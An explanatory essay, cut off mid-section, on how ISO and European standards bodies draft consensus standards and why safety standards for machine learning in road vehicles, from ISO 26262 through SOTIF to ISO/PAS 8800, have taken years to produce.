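# Why consensus safety standards for machine learning take so long, and what that costs

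## What a consensus standard is and how one is made

A consensus standard is a technical document that a recognised standards body approves after its committees have heard objections and tried to settle those that persist. A standard might specify the dimensions of a screw thread, or the steps an engineer should follow to show that a brake controller is safe. The best-known publisher is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO shares its procedures with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. CEN and CENELEC are their private European counterparts.

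Most standards are voluntary. They gain force when a customer writes one into a contract, an inspector accepts one as evidence, or a legislature attaches a benefit to following one.

These bodies have spent years on standards for machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its guidance on AI in road vehicles. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write standards that would later support the EU's AI Act. More than four years later, in reply to a September 2025 inquiry, the European Commission, the EU's executive, said those standards were still in development. Some of that time went on the procedures, which are based on a particular meaning of "consensus".

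### Consensus and unanimity

The joint ISO/IEC *Directives* (2026) define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Only opposition from an important part of the affected interests counts. The committee must also have tried to take every party's view into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity is not necessary. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance uses the same definition of consensus and defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes.

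If one delegation rejects a testing requirement that everyone else accepts, the committee's chair, with the committee manager, first decides whether this is "sustained opposition". The objectors must have voiced the objection at a minuted meeting and kept to it, an important part of the interest concerned must share it, and it must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee agreed. If the objection does not meet these conditions, the chair records it and the work continues. If it does, the chair must try in good faith to resolve it but does not have to succeed. The objectors can then appeal.

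An objector therefore has a right to be heard but cannot veto the standard. The chair also has considerable influence, because the chair decides case by case which interests count as "concerned".

This test applies only while a committee is working on its draft. Once the draft goes out to national ballot, votes decide the outcome, and a delegation that has objected for years still has only one vote.

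### From proposal to publication

ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* assign every project a number. The first two digits give the stage and the last two give the step within it. For example, 40.20 means that an enquiry ballot has opened, 40.60 that it has closed, and 40.93 that the committee will hold another ballot. The table below lists the stages with the thresholds and times from the 2026 Directives. "P-members" are the participating national bodies, which commit to working on a committee's drafts and to voting.

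| Code | Stage | Document | What moves it on | Nominal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | Committee decision | Up to 24 months, then cancellation |
| 10 | Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from at least four or five of them | 12-week ballot, or 8 |
| 20 | Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | No separate limit |
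| 30 | Committee | Committee draft | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it | 8 weeks for comments, up to 16 |
| 40 | Enquiry | Draft International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members voting in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week ballot |
| 50 | Approval | Final draft International Standard | Same thresholds as enquiry | 6-week ballot |
| 60 | Publication | International Standard | Final corrections | 6 weeks |
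| 90 | Review | Published standard | Committee confirms, revises, amends or withdraws it | First review within 5 years |
| 95 | Withdrawal | Published standard | Committee decision | At least 6 weeks if by correspondence |

Most of the debate happens in the committee stage. National bodies send in comments on the draft, the secretariat compiles them within four weeks, and the committee must respond to every one. If a meeting ends without agreement, another draft goes out within 12 weeks for a new round of comments. There is no limit on the number of rounds. If the chair doubts whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the question. The chair may also skip the committee stage if the working group's experts already agree.

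At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to every national body for a vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members (the committee's participating members) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" without technical reasons. The second condition is usually harder to meet. If only P-members vote, it requires three-quarters in favour, so a vote of 21 for and 9 against would meet the first condition and still fail. The two-thirds condition decides the result only when enough other countries vote yes to bring the share of votes against down to a quarter or less.

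A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee works through the comments and prepares a final draft, or runs a second enquiry of eight weeks. In the final ballot, national bodies vote yes or no on a fixed text. ISO holds any technical comments until the next review, so a national body that notices an outdated passage at this point can only vote against the whole document or accept the passage.

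The default windows for voting and commenting add up to 38 weeks. The rest of a project's time goes on drafting, answering comments, editing and waiting for meetings. ISO's central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The count starts when the project enters the work programme, after the proposal ballot, and stops before the final vote. In total, the rules allow a project to last more than six and a half years from preliminary item to publication.

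ISO (2026) announced these limits in a circular to its members, saying that they would apply from 5 October 2026 and describing the timeline as stricter. Before that date, committees worked under the rules of ISO/IEC (2024), which let them choose 18, 24 or 36 months to publication and allowed one extension of up to nine months. The formal outer limit has therefore grown, since committees used to have at most 45 months to publish and now have 48 months just to reach the approval stage. The limit on the preliminary stage has tightened from three years to two. ISO/PAS 8800 was drafted entirely under earlier rules.

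### Four kinds of document

An International Standard is the most demanding document a committee can publish, and ISO has three lighter forms. A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing, or a draft that failed to win enough support as a full standard. A publicly available specification, or PAS, meets an urgent market need. Both may contain requirements, but a technical report can contain only information, such as a survey of national practice or the reasoning behind another standard.

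| Document | Vote needed to publish | Life under the 2024 rules | Life under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No maximum; review at least every 5 years | No maximum; first review within 5 years, later ones up to 12 years apart |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | 6 years recommended, with a review by year 3 | Same as an International Standard |
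| PAS | Simple majority of P-members voting | 3 years, renewable once for 3 more | 6 years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical report | Simple majority of P-members voting | No maximum | Same as an International Standard |

The PAS is the quick option because little of the procedure is compulsory. A simple majority is enough to start the project, a working group writes the text, and the only mandatory stage is an eight-week ballot, with no enquiry to all national bodies. In exchange, the document has a weaker standing. It must not conflict with an existing International Standard, ISO may publish competing specifications on the same subject, and it expires. By the end of its term, the committee has to convert it to another type of document or let it lapse.

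Under the 2024 rules, a committee could also take a draft that had failed its enquiry or final ballot and publish it as a PAS. ISO has removed that option, and a failed draft can now be published only as a technical specification.

The new review intervals take effect in May 2027. Twelve years between reviews is a long time for a text about machine learning. A committee can open a revision at any time, but a revision is a new project that goes through drafting and ballots again.

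### The European route

Since 1985 the EU has limited much of its product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into the Commission's oversight of the AI standards. The process starts when the Commission sends a standardisation request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose technical boards vote on whether to accept it. A European standard that answers such a request and supports an EU law is called a harmonised standard.

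For the AI Act, the request covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those in the Act's listed uses and regulated products that face its strictest product duties. The European Commission's FAQ on the subject lists ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

CEN and CENELEC first look for international work they can use, and under standing agreements they can adopt an ISO or IEC standard in full. ISO and IEC already had an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

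Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Commission officials also attend, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that there were seven of them. They explain the law and point out where a draft departs from it, but they don't write the text or vote.

The later steps resemble ISO's. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the chair aims for unanimity, or consensus if that fails. In case of doubt, the chair can let the committee's members decide by majority. The draft then goes out for public comment and national voting, a stage called enquiry that lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks beforehand. The committee must decide what to do about each comment. It may hold a second enquiry, but not a third.

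The formal vote comes next and lasts eight weeks, with no extension possible. Before it opens, staff need two weeks to edit the draft and the national committees need five to translate it, according to CENELEC's *Formal Vote* guidance, because European standards appear in English, French and German. The enquiry, editing, translation and vote therefore take 27 weeks, not counting any time spent answering comments. The committee may skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive and it accepts no technical changes. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC turned to this option to speed up the AI standards.

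CEN and CENELEC have more elaborate voting rules than ISO. In CEN, a standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must hold 65% of the population of all the countries voting. In CENELEC, it needs a simple majority and 71% of the weighted votes. For standards that the Commission has requested, both bodies count the votes twice, once for all members and once for a subgroup called "Blue-type" members in the rules. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes the double count to a 2022 EU regulation on standardisation. If the subgroup approves a standard and the full membership does not, the standard passes. If the full membership approves it and the subgroup does not, the technical board looks for a consensus, and if it finds none, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote.

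Unlike an ISO standard, a European standard also binds the bodies that voted on it. Once a project starts, members may not publish a national standard that would conflict with it. If the standard passes on the ordinary count, every member has to issue it unchanged as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This applies even to members that voted against it, which gives them a fair reason to fight hard over a draft.

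Passing the vote does not give the standard legal effect. The Commission checks the finished text against its request and the law. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step called citation. The European Parliament or a member state can then lodge a formal objection, after which the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### What citation changes

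Citation creates a presumption of conformity, so whoever follows the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. The Commission explains in its FAQ that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a product has to show that it falls short. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission put this more strongly and less exactly when it wrote that manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant".

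For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applicants, one of the Act's high-risk uses, must run a risk management system under Article 9. If a cited standard covers Article 9 and the company follows it, the authority must start by assuming that the company has met Article 9. The company may use its own methods instead, but it must then show that they satisfy Article 9.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. A standard on risk management gives a company no presumption under Article 10, which covers data, unless the annex links one of the standard's clauses to that article. Much of the drafting effort goes into this matching, because a clause can be sound engineering and still leave part of a legal duty uncovered.

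It is legally unusual for a privately written document to shift the burden of proof, and two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice addressed the status of such documents. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of stone fill that had damaged a building in Ireland, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The Court held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of EU law. But it also held that a national court deciding a contract claim did not have to treat the presumption as proof that the goods were of merchantable quality.

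In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a non-profit organisation of that name and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the copyright in them. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to be able to read rules that carry legal consequences. It did not decide whether standards can be protected by copyright.

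The reach of the two rulings is still disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argued to the Ombudsman that if harmonised standards are law, the Commission must make their drafting as open as lawmaking, including by naming the employers of the experts in JTC 21. The Commission accepted that *James Elliott* obliges it to monitor the work in detail and check the result, but maintained that the technical content is the responsibility of the standards bodies. Its staff had earlier told the group that they held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Both positions are consistent with the judgments, which settled the status of a standard after citation but not how open the drafting must be in the years before.

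The rulings affect how long standards take, because if a cited standard is law, the Commission can lose in court over a careless one. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it keeps improving its checks for this reason. It has issued guidance on verifying standards before citation and decided to assess the AI standards with its own staff.

### Vehicle standards work differently

The Commission did not request ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's guidance for cars, and following the guidance creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

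Vehicle safety standards get their force in less direct ways. A carmaker can require its suppliers by contract to follow one. In type approval, where an authority checks a vehicle model against regulations before it goes on sale, a manufacturer can cite a recognised standard as evidence of sound engineering. After an accident, a court may look at published standards to determine the state of the art when the vehicle went on sale. Either side can use a standard as evidence. A manufacturer that ignored it has to explain why, but one that followed it can still lose if better methods were available.

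The AI Act leaves most safety-related AI in vehicles to vehicle law. In the text that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 2(2) and Section B of Annex I exempt high-risk AI in products under the type-approval regulations for motor vehicles from most of the Act. A pedestrian-detection system in a car can count as high-risk, yet the duties that JTC 21's standards support do not apply to it directly. Those duties can still affect it later, because the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules on AI safety components. The exemption covers only high-risk AI, so a dashboard chatbot that is not high-risk remains subject to the Act's transparency rules.

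## Vehicle safety standards meet machine learning, 2011 to 2022

Carmakers already had a safety standard for software when they began putting trained neural networks into cars in the 2010s. That standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Cadence, a chip-design software company, dates the start of the standard's development to 2006, and ISO dated the finished text 15 November 2011. By those dates, the work took between five and six years and ended about a year before deep neural networks became the leading method of recognising objects in images.

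The committee wrote ISO 26262 for software that people program. Over the next decade, it addressed software trained on data mostly by publishing other documents alongside the standard.

### How ISO 26262 works

An engineer who follows ISO 26262 starts from dangers on the road and works down to individual pieces of code, collecting evidence on the way.

The work begins with a hazard analysis. The team lists the ways a system could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction could hurt someone. It then rates every combination on three scales: how severe the injury would be (1 to 3), how often the situation occurs (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (the lowest) to D. The standard has a lookup table, but adding the three ratings gives the same answer: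 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For totals below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

A driverless car failing to brake for someone crossing a city street is an ASIL D hazard because the injury could be fatal (3), the car encounters people crossing on almost every trip (4), and nobody in the car can step in (3). With an attentive driver, the last rating might fall to 2 or 1 and the level to C or B.

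For each hazard, the team derives a safety goal, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path". According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), the goal takes on the level of its hazard, and so does every requirement that engineers derive from the goal.

Software has its own volume, Part 6, which follows the "V model" of engineering. On the way down the V, engineers write safety requirements for the software, divide it into components (the architecture), and design and code the smallest components (the units). On the way up, they test the units against their designs, then the assembled software against the architecture, then the finished software against the safety requirements. An assessor should be able to trace any safety goal to the code that implements it and to the tests that check that code.

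Part 6 also has tables that rate software techniques at each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. In the table on handling errors, for example, graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced function instead of failing outright) is recommended at levels A and B and highly recommended at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy has no recommendation at A and B but is highly recommended at D. A company may use other methods if it can justify them.

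Companies have interpreted ISO 26262 in different ways. O'Reilly's *ISO 26262*, a practitioner's notes on using the standard, attributes these differences to consensus drafting, in which the committee chose wording that many experts could accept. The standard therefore left some questions open even for software without machine learning.

### Why a pedestrian detector does not fit

Suppose a car recognises pedestrians with a neural network trained on labelled camera images. The team can still identify the hazard, assign ASIL D, set the safety goal and require the component to identify pedestrians. The difficulty comes at the next level of requirements, where an engineer has to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

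Rules can partly specify what counts as a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, the software can reject any taller detection as false. But they also cite evidence that rules can only partly define human categories like this one, and that people need examples as well. No list of rules will cover a child in a costume, a man bent over a pushchair and a woman half hidden by a parked van. Training images take the place of the specification in a learned detector, and they are always incomplete. Dangerous cases are the most likely to be missing because they are often rare.

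An assessor can find the function in a brake controller that implements a given requirement, but can't do the same in a neural network, because millions of numerical weights jointly produce every answer and no particular group of them handles pushchairs. Some of the usual tests are also of little use. Under ISO 26262, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have executed, but a network runs much the same calculations on every image, so a test with a single photograph can execute nearly all of the code while showing almost nothing about the network's safety.

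Testing a detector on images gives only an estimate of its error rate. If the detector finds all of 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. That bound applies only to pedestrians like the ones in the sample.

The word "malfunction" raises a separate problem. The network can miss a man in dark clothes at dusk even when the camera and processor are working and the software is doing exactly the calculation that the engineers built. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) deals with hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" and excludes a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well it works when nothing is broken. The 2011 edition drew the same boundary. As Chaussis (2021), a safety expert at Renault, put it, the series "assumes that the intended function is safe". Here the intended function is unsafe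 because the network cannot reliably detect people at dusk.

This reading is open to dispute. Salay and colleagues argued that a wrong output is a failure whether bad code or bad training data caused it, and that the standard's existing failure analysis therefore applied. On their view, a fault in the training set caused the detector to miss the man. The choice affects what engineers do next, since on this view they look for the fault in the data, while on the other they ask whether the detector is good enough to use at dusk at all. ISO later took mainly the second view, though not consistently.

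### The 2017 count of usable methods

Salay and colleagues credit Spanfelner and others with noticing the specification problem in a 2012 paper, only a year after the standard came out. Salay's group, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, checked the 2011 edition systematically and found that machine learning affected two of its ten parts, the one containing the hazard analysis and Part 6 on software.

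The researchers counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to units and the rest to the architecture. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside units and would connect the units with conventional code, so their results concern the 34 unit techniques. They classified each technique by whether it could work on a trained model.

| Assessment | Example | Reason |
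|---|---|---|
| Applies unchanged | Injecting faults to see how the component reacts | Testers can break a network's links or alter its weights |
| Applies if adapted | Walk-through, in which colleagues read through a design or code together | People cannot read a network's weights as they read code |
| Does not apply | Ban on using one variable name for several purposes | A trained model has no counterpart to variable names |

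About 40% of the 34 techniques did not apply at all, and the share was similar among only the recommended ones. Many of the highly recommended techniques carried over unchanged, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, so the standard was less useful at the higher levels, where the risk was greatest.

The 40% figure is a poor measure of how much safety was lost. A rule about variable names keeps people from misreading code, so a component without variable names loses little by ignoring it. The tables' omissions were more serious. They had been written for programs, and a detector could satisfy every row that still applied even if its training images included no wheelchair users. The count also reflects three researchers' judgement of an edition that ISO has since replaced.

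Several of their recommendations still look practical. They wanted ISO to state the intent of each technique, so that the ban on reusing variable names would become "use an accepted way of making the component clear". They also wanted requirements for specifying training data and measuring its coverage. They doubted that better data alone could ever make the error rate low enough for high integrity levels, so they called for fault tolerance. They suggested running two detectors trained on different data and treating disagreement as a warning, or restricting the learned component to actions already known to be safe.

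They advised against "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network has no stable components for an assessor to examine, and its internal structure can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it on slightly different data.

A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed each requirement in Part 6 and proposed additions for components trained by supervised learning. It still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy".

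By then, ISO was finishing the second edition of ISO 26262. The revision was probably under way by 5 November 2015, the date from which ISO's catalogue links the new edition to the old one. The drafts were ready in September 2016, and Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design* gave January 2018 as the planned publication date. ISO published the edition in mid-December 2018, eleven months late. It extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles and added guidance on semiconductors, but still did not cover nominal performance. The Waterloo analysis had appeared a year after the drafts, which was late for proposing such large changes. In October 2024, ISO registered a project for the next edition of at least one part of the standard.

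### Safety without a fault

The working group responsible for ISO 26262 addressed the performance problem in a separate document. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A working draft existed by 24 February 2017, and ISO published the document as ISO/PAS 21448 on 10 January 2019. It was a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce than a full standard but expires.

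ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) applies to systems that can behave dangerously even when they are "free from the faults addressed in the ISO 26262 series". Its first example is a function that fails to comprehend a situation correctly, and it mentions machine learning by name.

The document sorts driving scenarios into four areas. For the pedestrian detector they might look like this:

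| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult on a crossing in daylight, whom the detector finds reliably | Area 2: a man in dark clothes at dusk, whom tests show it often misses |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unusual case that nobody has tested but the detector would handle | Area 3: someone carrying a large mirror, whom it would miss and nobody has thought of |

Engineers try to make Area 1 larger and Areas 2 and 3 smaller. They can improve the detector's performance at dusk or prevent the system from operating then. Either step moves the scenario from Area 2 to Area 1. Area 3 is harder to shrink because nobody can list what is in it. Engineers search it with long test drives, simulation and systematic analysis, and each dangerous scenario they find moves to Area 2. The aim is to shrink Area 3 "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". Before release, the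 team has to argue that the remaining risk in both areas is acceptable.

This suits a learned function much better than ISO 26262 does, because it doesn't depend on a complete definition of a pedestrian and it allows for detector errors as long as dangerous ones are rare enough. Retraining is still awkward because, as Salay and colleagues had pointed out, a retrained model can differ greatly in structure from its predecessor, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. If engineers add images taken at dusk and retrain, the detector may start missing people it used to find, so they have to check Area 1 again as well.

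The 2019 document also required little. Only the short statements of objectives in eight of its clauses were normative. A company could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had met them. This left room for new techniques, but it also let two companies support the same claim with very different evidence.

Its guidance on machine learning is a two-page annex in a 54-page document. The annex describes a training process in which engineers collect data on test tracks, in simulation and on public roads, label it, check the labels, and train the model. They then test the model on the training data and again on a separately collected set, to check whether it has learned coincidences instead of the features that matter. ISO also recommends analysing the process for sources of bias, such as a narrow choice of routes, vehicles or drivers.

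All of this is sensible, and a competent machine learning team would already have known most of it. The annex leaves developers to choose "suitable pass-fail criteria". It does not specify how much data is enough, how that amount should vary with the integrity level, or which tests to repeat after retraining. The committee also had not settled how to classify machine learning errors. The document's introduction treats them as performance limitations, but the annex warns that training can introduce "systematic faults", a term from ISO 26262.

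Turning the specification into a full International Standard took more than three years. ISO's national members could vote on the draft, by then 169 pages long, between 20 January and 14 April 2021. Chaussis said that year that the target was still the first quarter of 2022 despite the pandemic, and ISO's catalogue lists a due date of 21 February. ISO 21448 came out four months late, on 30 June 2022, and replaced the 2019 specification.

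The finished standard has 181 pages, more than three times as many as the specification. The earlier text was mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human supervises. ISO's published scope for the new one covers levels 1 to 5, up to cars that need no driver anywhere. The table of contents in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) also lists a new clause on activities during operation. This matters for learned software because some dangerous scenarios will show up only after sale.

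The standard still gave machine learning little space. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a slide presentation by an industry head of regulatory affairs, locates the guidance in section D.2, "Implications for Machine Learning". Annex D covers several special topics in 20 pages, about a ninth of the standard. ISO's project record shows that the next edition had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026.

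### From a white paper to ISO/TS 5083

A second line of work began outside ISO. On 2 July 2019 eleven companies, including Audi, Baidu, BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, published the white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*. The mapping company HERE (2019), one of the eleven, described it as a non-binding framework for developing and testing automated passenger vehicles. The companies had started work in autumn 2018, and they applied to ISO for a technical report on 4 September 2019, according to the presentation *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019).

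ISO published the report, ISO/TR 4804, on 3 December 2020, fifteen months after the application. The process was probably fast because the companies already had a text, and because a technical report contains only information, so nobody had to accept new requirements.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020) covers cars at levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves under set conditions. It lists validating systems based on machine learning as one of five key challenges in testing such cars, and has a twelve-page annex on deep neural networks. In their presentation, the companies had recommended treating a learned algorithm as one software component in a modular system, much as the Waterloo researchers had. Engineers would define, specify, develop and evaluate the network, then deploy and monitor it. Each step would produce evidence for the safety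 case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough.

The successor took much longer. ISO marked the report for revision on 11 May 2022, to become a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083. In March 2023 Simkin expected publication by the end of that year. An ISO draft is dated 5 November 2024, and the specification appeared on 29 April 2025, about sixteen months later than Simkin expected.

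ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) contains requirements as well as advice, but its annex on AI safety, which grew to seventeen pages, is still only informative. The specification exempts any automated driving system that was in operation or under development before publication, and ISO 26262 has a similar exemption. A development programme that began in 2021 could therefore finish without coming under the new specification. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publishing it.

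The table gives the earliest date on which each project was visibly under way. Some may have started earlier, so the durations are minimums.

| Document | Under way by | Published | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, first edition | 2006 | 15 November 2011 | 5 to 6 years |
| ISO 26262, second edition | 5 November 2015 | Mid-December 2018 | 3 years 1 month |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | 24 February 2017 | 10 January 2019 | 1 year 10 months |
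| ISO 21448 | 10 January 2019, counting from the PAS | 30 June 2022 | 3 years 5 months |
| ISO/TR 4804 | 4 September 2019 | 3 December 2020 | 1 year 3 months |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 11 May 2022 | 29 April 2025 | 2 years 11 months |

Counting from the publication of ISO/TR 4804 instead, its replacement took four years and five months.

### What engineers still lacked in 2021

An engineer who had to certify a pedestrian detector in 2021 had several documents to consult. ISO 26262 covered the processor and the conventional code around the network. The 2019 SOTIF specification described how to look for dangerous scenarios. Its much longer successor was on sale as a draft, and Chaussis considered that draft usable in practice. ISO/TR 4804 gave advice on neural networks, and UL 4600, an American standard from outside ISO, covered the safety of autonomous products.

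ISO had not supplied an agreed way to judge the network itself. An assessor might ask how many people in wheelchairs the training images should include, or how low the miss rate must be at ASIL D compared with ASIL B. The assessor would also want to know what evidence could replace the Part 6 methods that no longer applied, and how much testing to repeat after each round of training. Companies had to find their own answers and persuade their assessors to accept them.

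Some of these questions had no good technical answer in 2021, so a faster committee could not have resolved them. Nobody knew, for example, how to derive an acceptable error rate for a neural network from an integrity level. Other gaps were easier to close. Salay and colleagues had recommended in 2017 written specifications and coverage measures for training data, and a committee could have required both without waiting for new research. By 2021 ISO had published advice on data collection but no such requirements, and ISO/PAS 8800 would have to fill this gap between ISO 26262 and SOTIF.

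## The drafting of ISO/PAS 8800, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, ISO began work on a document to fill that gap. The project proposal, *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed guidance that would fit with ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard, close the gaps in ISO 26262 for AI components, and reconcile the machine learning advice already in annexes to other ISO documents. The guidance would apply to any AI technique and any vehicle function.

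### Thirty-nine months to publication

ISO registered the project on 10 September 2021 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document with few compulsory steps. It assigned the drafting to Working Group 14 of its subcommittee on vehicle electronics. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the testing and consulting company UL Solutions, reports that the group includes experts from 17 countries.

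Regulators heard about the project almost at once. ISO described it to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, in a document dated 24 September 2021 (ISO, 2021). GRVA noted the link with its own work and agreed to receive updates at a later session.

In March 2023, eighteen months after registration, Simkin reported that the text was still an internal draft and expected publication by March 2024. It came out on 13 December 2024, about nine months later than Simkin expected and 39 months after registration. The 2019 SOTIF specification, also a PAS, had taken 22 months from its earliest known draft, though the document was less than a third as long.

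The project finished six months before the due date in ISO's catalogue record, 10 June 2025. That date was probably an outer limit rather than a planned finish, because it falls exactly 45 months after registration, the longest that the 2024 rules allowed.

Drafting took most of the 39 months. Nearly 35 had passed by 6 August 2024, the date on the ballot draft. According to ISO, national bodies voted on it from 21 August to 16 October. ISO then took another eight weeks to publish.

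ISO opens a project's full documents only to committee members, so outsiders can see little of what the working group argued about. One version of the August draft, however, shows tracked changes from the committee draft before it. In its contents list and introduction, most of the changes are editorial, and the clauses stay the same. The clause structure and page count also stayed the same after the later ballot. The members had probably settled most of their disagreements before the summer of 2024.

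The committee draft cited ISO/TS 5083, the specification on automated driving, as a 2024 publication. In one of the tracked changes, the editors replaced the year with a blank, and ISO/TS 5083 was not published until April 2025. The two documents depended on each other, because ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises concepts from an annex of ISO/TS 5083 and that annex applies ISO/PAS 8800.

### Requirements and examples

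The published text, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers some functions that the SOTIF standard does not. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but does not interpret the car's surroundings.

ISO/PAS 8800 says in its introduction that AI has so many uses, and is changing so fast, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements", on either the process or the product, that would keep the remaining risk acceptably low. Each development team must instead build its own assurance argument, a structured case that the AI in its vehicle is safe enough.

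The requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 are short and general. Clauses 7 to 15 each have a sub-clause headed "General requirements", and together these take up about ten of the 110 pages before the annexes. The clauses also contain workflows, explanations and examples, and each ends with a list of work products, the documents that the work should produce. All eight annexes are informative, so nobody has to follow them.

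| Clause | Subject | Pages | Related informative annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safety management and lifecycle | 28–34 | A: overview and workflow |
| 8 | Assurance argument | 35–41 | B: an example argument |
| 9 | Deriving safety requirements | 41–56 | D: safety-related properties; H: performance metrics |
| 10 | Choice of technology and architecture | 56–62 | F: software units in neural networks; G: architectural and development measures |
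| 11 | Data | 62–77 | None specifically |
| 12 | Verification and validation | 78–91 | H: performance metrics |
| 13 | Safety analysis | 91–97 | E: a worked hazard analysis |
| 14 | Measures during operation | 97–106 | G: monitoring and model changes |
| 15 | Development frameworks and tools | 106–110 | None specifically |

Annex C is ISO's gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. It came seven years after the Waterloo researchers published theirs, and it covers Part 4, on the system level, and Part 6, on software. The annex is informative, not binding, so a company and its assessor can still disagree about which of ISO 26262's software methods a neural network has to satisfy.

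### From requirements to the road

ISO based the lifecycle in clause 7 on the V model of ISO 26262. Vehicle-level engineers pass safety requirements down to the "AI system", which contains at least one trained model or other AI component. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model inside it, while ISO 26262 still covers the conventional parts, such as a program that prepares camera images for the model.

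The lifecycle also has a team send a requirement back to the vehicle-level engineers if it finds that it cannot collect suitable training data or that the detector does not work well in new surroundings. The engineers can then add a second kind of sensor or restrict where the feature operates.

Clause 9 covers how to turn a requirement such as "detect pedestrians" into something engineers can check, which they had been unable to do under ISO 26262. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), engineers start with the functional and safety requirements they have been given and a definition of the inputs the system will face. They then add the results of safety analysis, weaknesses found in use, and desirable properties such as robustness.

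Because a pedestrian still can't be defined completely, the team can instead write a kind of contract, which requires the model to reach a stated level of performance as long as the inputs meet stated assumptions. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) discusses such contracts for machine learning in general, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes one for pedestrian detection. A team might promise, for example, that the detector will miss no more than a given share of people who are within 50 metres and at least half visible.

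The team then has to choose a metric and a threshold, and the choice of metric can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in one camera frame out of ten. If the first detector's misses are scattered, the car still detects the person almost continuously. If the second detector's misses come in a row, the car may drive for a second or more without detecting anyone. A requirement based only on the miss rate per frame would treat the two detectors as equally safe.

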